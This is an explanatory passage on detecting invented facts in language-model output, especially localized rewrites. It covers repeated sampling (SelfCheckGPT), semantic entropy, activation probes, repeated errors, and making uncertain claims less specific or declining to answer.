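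Models can also struggle to find the relevant fact among other material. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested flagship models from six companies on question answering. Their accuracy was between 82.9% and 89.4% with clean evidence, and between 67.5% and 80.5% when the evidence was buried. The drop was 4 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and nearly 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The founding date of a small town's school, for example, may appear only once, far down a long page about something else.

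## Detecting invention from the model's own uncertainty

When a search finds no page on a school's founding date, or misses the one line that gives it, the model's own answers can still hint at whether it invented the date. If it learned the date from many pages, it will usually give the same answer each time. If it is guessing, it may give 1952 once and 1961 the next time. Several detectors use this idea, and they need no outside source when they run. They work best on questions with one right answer, which a request for a local counterpart usually isn't.

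### Comparing repeated samples

A language model chooses each word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how large a part chance plays. At temperature 0 a model gives nearly the same text every time, while at temperature 1 the same prompt can produce quite different passages. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used those differences to find errors:

1. The model writes the main passage at temperature 0.
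2. It writes 20 more passages from the same prompt at temperature 1.
3. A language model judges whether each of the 20 passages supports each sentence of the main one. "Yes" counts as 0 and "no" as 1.
4. The average is the sentence's score. A sentence that none of the 20 passages supports scores 1 and is probably invented.

They also tried four other ways of comparing the passages. The one that needs the least computation counts how often each word occurs across all the passages and scores a sentence by its rarest word. In passages about a band, for example, a drummer's name that appeared only once would stand out.

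For the test, GPT-3 wrote Wikipedia-style articles on 238 subjects, mostly people, and annotators found errors in 73% of the sentences. Detectors were scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes the share of flagged sentences that are wrong as a detector flags more sentences. Flagging at random would score 73.0. The method above scored 93.4, compared with 83.2 for a detector that used the average probability GPT-3 gave its own words.

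Finding the wholly wrong sentences in partly correct articles was much harder. The score was 53.2, compared with 29.7 for random flagging. It rose to 65.3 when Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, but this replacement made almost no difference on the easier task. A localized rewrite with the right entity and one or two wrong details is closer to the harder task.

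A sentence in a rewrite can also have the right city but the wrong year. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) applies the same comparison to individual facts. Fact-level scores helped a model correct the text more than sentence-level scores did.

Researchers now use SelfCheckGPT mainly as a baseline for newer methods. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, tested it on short factual questions. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5. For one small open-weight model, two versions of SelfCheckGPT scored between 0.55 and 0.69.

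### Grouping answers by meaning

"Founded in 1945" and "it dates from 1945" are different sentences with the same meaning, so a detector shouldn't count them as disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by sampling ten answers to a question and sorting them into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model decides. *Semantic entropy* then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

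SE = −Σᵢ P(Cᵢ) log P(Cᵢ)

Here Cᵢ is a group and P(Cᵢ) is the probability that an answer falls into it. If the model's developer doesn't reveal probabilities, the share of samples in each group can replace P(Cᵢ) and works about as well. The entropy is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing, and it grows as they spread across more groups.

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated from the exact wording. It remains a standard method. In tests by Li, Dai and Li, it scored between 0.66 and 0.78 on three later small models.

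Farquhar and colleagues also adapted the method to biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people, chosen because they had Wikipedia pages but little else about their lives online. They split the biographies into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer, because a regenerated sentence might describe the person's family when the original described a job. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times, and they calculated the entropy over the new answers and the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

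The method can mistake one date for two different answers when the model gives it at different levels of detail. When a model answered a question about the launch of a television service with "1 October 1998" twice and "1998" once, the method put the full date and the year in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes the same fault with "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century". A program that checks founding dates in rewrites should therefore reduce them all to the same level of detail, such as the year, before comparing them.

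### Reading activations at each name and date

As a language model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each *token* (a word or part of a word). Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained *probes*, small classifiers that estimate from these numbers whether a token belongs to an invented name, date or citation. The simplest probe is

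p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at a late stage of the model's processing, w and b are weights learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability. A name or date gets the highest score of any of its tokens, because in "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. The probe needs no extra samples, so it can flag a name as soon as the model has written it.

Training a probe does require sources. Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, labelled the names and dates in thousands of long texts. In a check with planted errors, it found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. It labelled some items as having too little evidence, and the researchers counted these as invented, so a probe trained this way might learn to flag true but obscure facts about small places.

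On long texts written by Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also trained small additions to the model reached 0.90. A form of semantic entropy reached 0.71. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of correct items, the better probe caught 72% of the invented ones.

Most details in a rewrite are right, so even at that rate most of the probe's flags would be false alarms. Suppose 6% of the details are wrong, roughly GPT-4's error rate judging by its LoFTI scores. Out of 1,000 details, the probe would flag 43 of the 60 wrong ones and 94 of the 940 right ones, so fewer than a third of its flags would be real errors. An editor could use it to decide what to look up first, but shouldn't delete everything it flags.

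Obeso and colleagues don't consider the probes reliable enough for production use. They also point out that many errors state a false relation between real things, with no invented name to find. Llama's claim that the band Nicotine is "from Kolkata" is an example, since both the band and the city exist.

### Fixing the entity before sampling

If a model rewrites the Avenged Sevenfold passage for Kolkata ten times, it might write about Cactus in four versions, Fossils in four and other local bands in the rest. All ten could be suitable, but semantic entropy would be high and SelfCheckGPT would find little support for any of them. This is likely to happen often, because most LoFTI items have several suitable counterparts.

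*Why Don't You Know?* measured how much harder it is to detect wrong answers when a question has several valid ones. The researchers wrote 539 questions in two forms, one with a single right answer and one that asked for any example from a list. They tested 16 uncertainty methods on five models and scored how well each method ranked wrong answers ahead of right ones for rejection, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. All 16 did worse when several answers were valid. The score for semantic entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.43, and the score for asking the model to state its confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.26.

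The remedy is to choose the entity once and then sample only its details, much as Farquhar and colleagues did with biographies:

1. Take the counterpart from the first draft.
2. Ask what it is and where it comes from, without naming the target location.
3. Turn each detail into a question that names the entity, such as "In what year did the Kolkata band Cactus form?"
4. Sample ten answers to each question, without showing the model the reference text, and calculate the entropy.

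In the second step, an open question such as "Which city is the Indian heavy metal band Nicotine from?" gives the model a chance to produce "Indore", whereas "Is Nicotine a band from Kolkata?" suggests an answer. The open question also goes from a name to a place, and models answer such questions more reliably than the reverse.

Suppose that ten answers about the founding year of Cactus are 1992 six times, 1994 twice, 1989 once and 2006 once. (These counts are made up for illustration.) With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is

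−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.57 bits

| Made-up set of ten answers | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| 1992 every time | 0 |
| The mixed set above, by year | 1.57 |
| The mixed set above, by decade | 0.92 |
| Ten different years | 3.32 |
| 2006 every time | 0 |

The mixed set suggests that the model has some information about the band but not a firm date. For an invented band such as The Mystic Moods, the years would probably vary much more, since the model has no information about it. High entropy on every detail would be a reason to doubt that the entity exists.

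Variation between counterparts is still useful for the 265 LoFTI items that have at most three suitable entities. If ten samples for one of these items name seven different people, at least four of the seven must be wrong.

### Errors that the model repeats

Ten answers of "2006" produce the same entropy as ten answers of "1992", although the accepted passage about Cactus gives 1992. Any method that depends on disagreement will miss an error that the model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only to detect arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations. (*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for the opposite kind, errors that recur however someone words the question.)

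Models repeat errors often enough that an editor who treats agreement between answers as proof will accept false ones. Li, Dai and Li had Llama 3 8B answer each question ten times, and for about 12% of its hallucinations all ten answers were identical. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when the model's answers to a question all had the same meaning, they were wrong nearly half the time.

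The share of repeated errors depends on the subject. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) compares errors that appear under every version of a prompt with errors that come and go. Most errors on a test of popular misconceptions were repeated, whereas a medical test produced many more random ones. In localization, a model seems likely to guess randomly at the opening date of a small library. Placing Milkha Singh in Khandra could be a repeated error, because he is the sort of famous runner a model would name each time.

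Carry-over may be the error most likely to recur when someone samples the whole passage again, because the prompt still contains the reference text and whatever led the model to copy from it. Ten rewrites of the Johns Hopkins passage could all contain the claim that the Indian Institute of Science followed a European research model. When checking one of them, SelfCheckGPT would count the other nine as support. This is a conjecture, but it is the reason for leaving the reference text out when asking about details. Even then, the model could still give an American answer it learned in training.

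Li, Dai and Li tried to make repeated errors easier to detect by fine-tuning models to phrase answers in more varied ways. For Qwen2.5 7B on trivia questions, this raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.73 to 0.84. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 0.80, so the varied phrasing added only 0.04 of the 0.11 gain.

Probes don't depend on disagreement, but they may not solve the problem either. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) argues that methods analysing a model's internal state at a single point also fail on errors the model repeats confidently. Carried-over words might be particularly hard for a probe, since it was trained on texts whose prompts contained no passage to copy from.

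The papers that introduced SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy and these probes don't test them on localized rewrites. Simon and colleagues relied on human graders, GPT-4 and web search. The GPT-4 biographies are the closest published case because they cover people with little written about them, but GPT-4 wrote them without a reference text and didn't have to find a counterpart.

As a first test, researchers could fairly easily run an existing probe on the LoFTI rewrites that people have already graded, because in the probe experiments a probe trained on one model usually worked nearly as well on text that another model had written. The short length of the passages shouldn't be a great obstacle, since probes that Obeso and colleagues trained only on long texts did nearly as well on short answers as probes trained on short answers.

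### Giving a less exact answer

A writing program can also use uncertainty to make a claim less specific before anyone sees the text. In the made-up example about Cactus, only six of the ten answers give 1992, but eight give a year in the 1990s. The program could therefore write "formed in the 1990s", which is less likely to be wrong than an exact year and more informative than no date.

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained models to make this choice themselves. The questions were about the birth and death dates and places of 1,640 prominent people. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the most exact value that at least 16 answers supported became its training target. For dates, this could be a full date, a year or a century, and for places, a city, region, country or continent. If at least 16 answers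 were usable but no value was supported by 16 of them, the target was "I don't know". After training, the model needs to answer each question only once.

To score the results, they gave 0 for no answer, −1 for a wrong one, and for a correct date

G = log(1000 ÷ w) ÷ log(1000 × 365)

where w is the length in years of the period that the answer covers. A correct full date earns 1, a year 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. If a model is certain of the year and gives the exact day with probability p of being right, the full date earns 2p − 1 on average. That beats the 0.54 for the year only when p is above 0.77.

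The table shows accuracy in percent and the average of this score, multiplied by 100, before and after training. A similar score for places depends on how many cities an answer leaves possible.

| Model | Accuracy, dates | Score, dates | Accuracy, places | Score, places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 13.8 → 56.0 | −73.5 → 3.5 | 31.1 → 47.6 | −34.1 → 9.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38.4 → 69.5 | −23.8 → 29.6 | 44.1 → 31.9 | −12.0 → 4.8 |
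| Qwen3.5 9B | 61.0 → 70.1 | 20.0 → 37.5 | 40.2 → 65.4 | −19.3 → 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0 → 62.6 | −2.6 → 15.5 | 59.5 → 61.0 | 19.2 → 16.5 |

Training improved both figures for dates in all four models, but the results for places were mixed. For Gemma, the largest model, the much simpler rule of cutting its original dates down to the year worked better. It raised accuracy from 50% to 83% and the score to 29.9, nearly twice what training achieved. The researchers picked the best level for this rule using the test results, which favours it somewhat. An editor can apply the same rule by hand, printing 1945 unless a source confirms 1 September 1945.

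Training also made Gemma decline to answer less often. On types of question it hadn't been trained on, its accuracy rose from 25% to 36%. But the researchers preferred no answer to a wrong one, and by that standard the original model won more comparisons than the trained one. In 916 of its 1,103 wins, the original model declined to answer and the trained model answered wrongly. Ellinger and Groh suggest that their 80% threshold may encourage answers despite disagreement, but they didn't test other thresholds.

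The training targets also reflect agreement rather than truth, so they would include any false association from training that the model repeats confidently. Ellinger and Groh cite work by Cheang and colleagues (2026) showing that models can do this. Ellinger and Groh's own experiments cover single questions in English, and their main set consists of very well-known people. They mention two other 2026 projects that replace weakly supported claims in longer texts with broader ones, which is closer to what a rewrite needs.

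### What a cautious rewrite loses

Dates, places and measurements can be stated more or less precisely, but most names can't. The only broader version of a vocalist's name is "a singer", which gives the reader almost no information, so a model that is uncertain of the name should leave it out. The table applies this rule to the Kolkata and Delhi bands.

| Result of sampling | Cautious rewrite | What the reader loses |
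|---|---|---|
| The years differ but the decade agrees | "Formed in the 1990s" | The exact year |
| The vocalist's name keeps changing | No vocalist | One detail of the original |
| Every detail about the band keeps changing | "No suitable band found" | The whole passage |

These losses make the rewritten text less like the original as well as less complete, because a decade is a poor match for an exact date even when it is correct. This is usually acceptable in a textbook, but not in a set of parallel passages meant for comparing founding dates.

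Declining to answer has the biggest downside. Obeso and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B stop and reply "I don't know" whenever the probe's score for any token passed a threshold. Without this rule, the model attempted about 80% of difficult factual questions and answered fewer than 30% of those correctly. Stopping made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers.

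A rule that stops the whole passage whenever one detail is flagged would be even harsher for a rewrite. If each correct detail has a 10% chance of a false alarm and the alarms are independent, a passage with five correct details would be stopped 41% of the time. It would be better to remove or soften only the flagged detail, and to reserve "none found" for doubts about the entity.

LoFTI's scores would barely penalize a cautious rewrite for leaving out details. "Cactus is a band from Kolkata" contains no false detail, so it would pass on factual correctness and answer an easy common question such as "Can you name a band?" A fair test of cautious rewriting would also have to count how many of the reference text's details have an equivalent in the rewrite, and how many of those equivalents are as exact as the original details.
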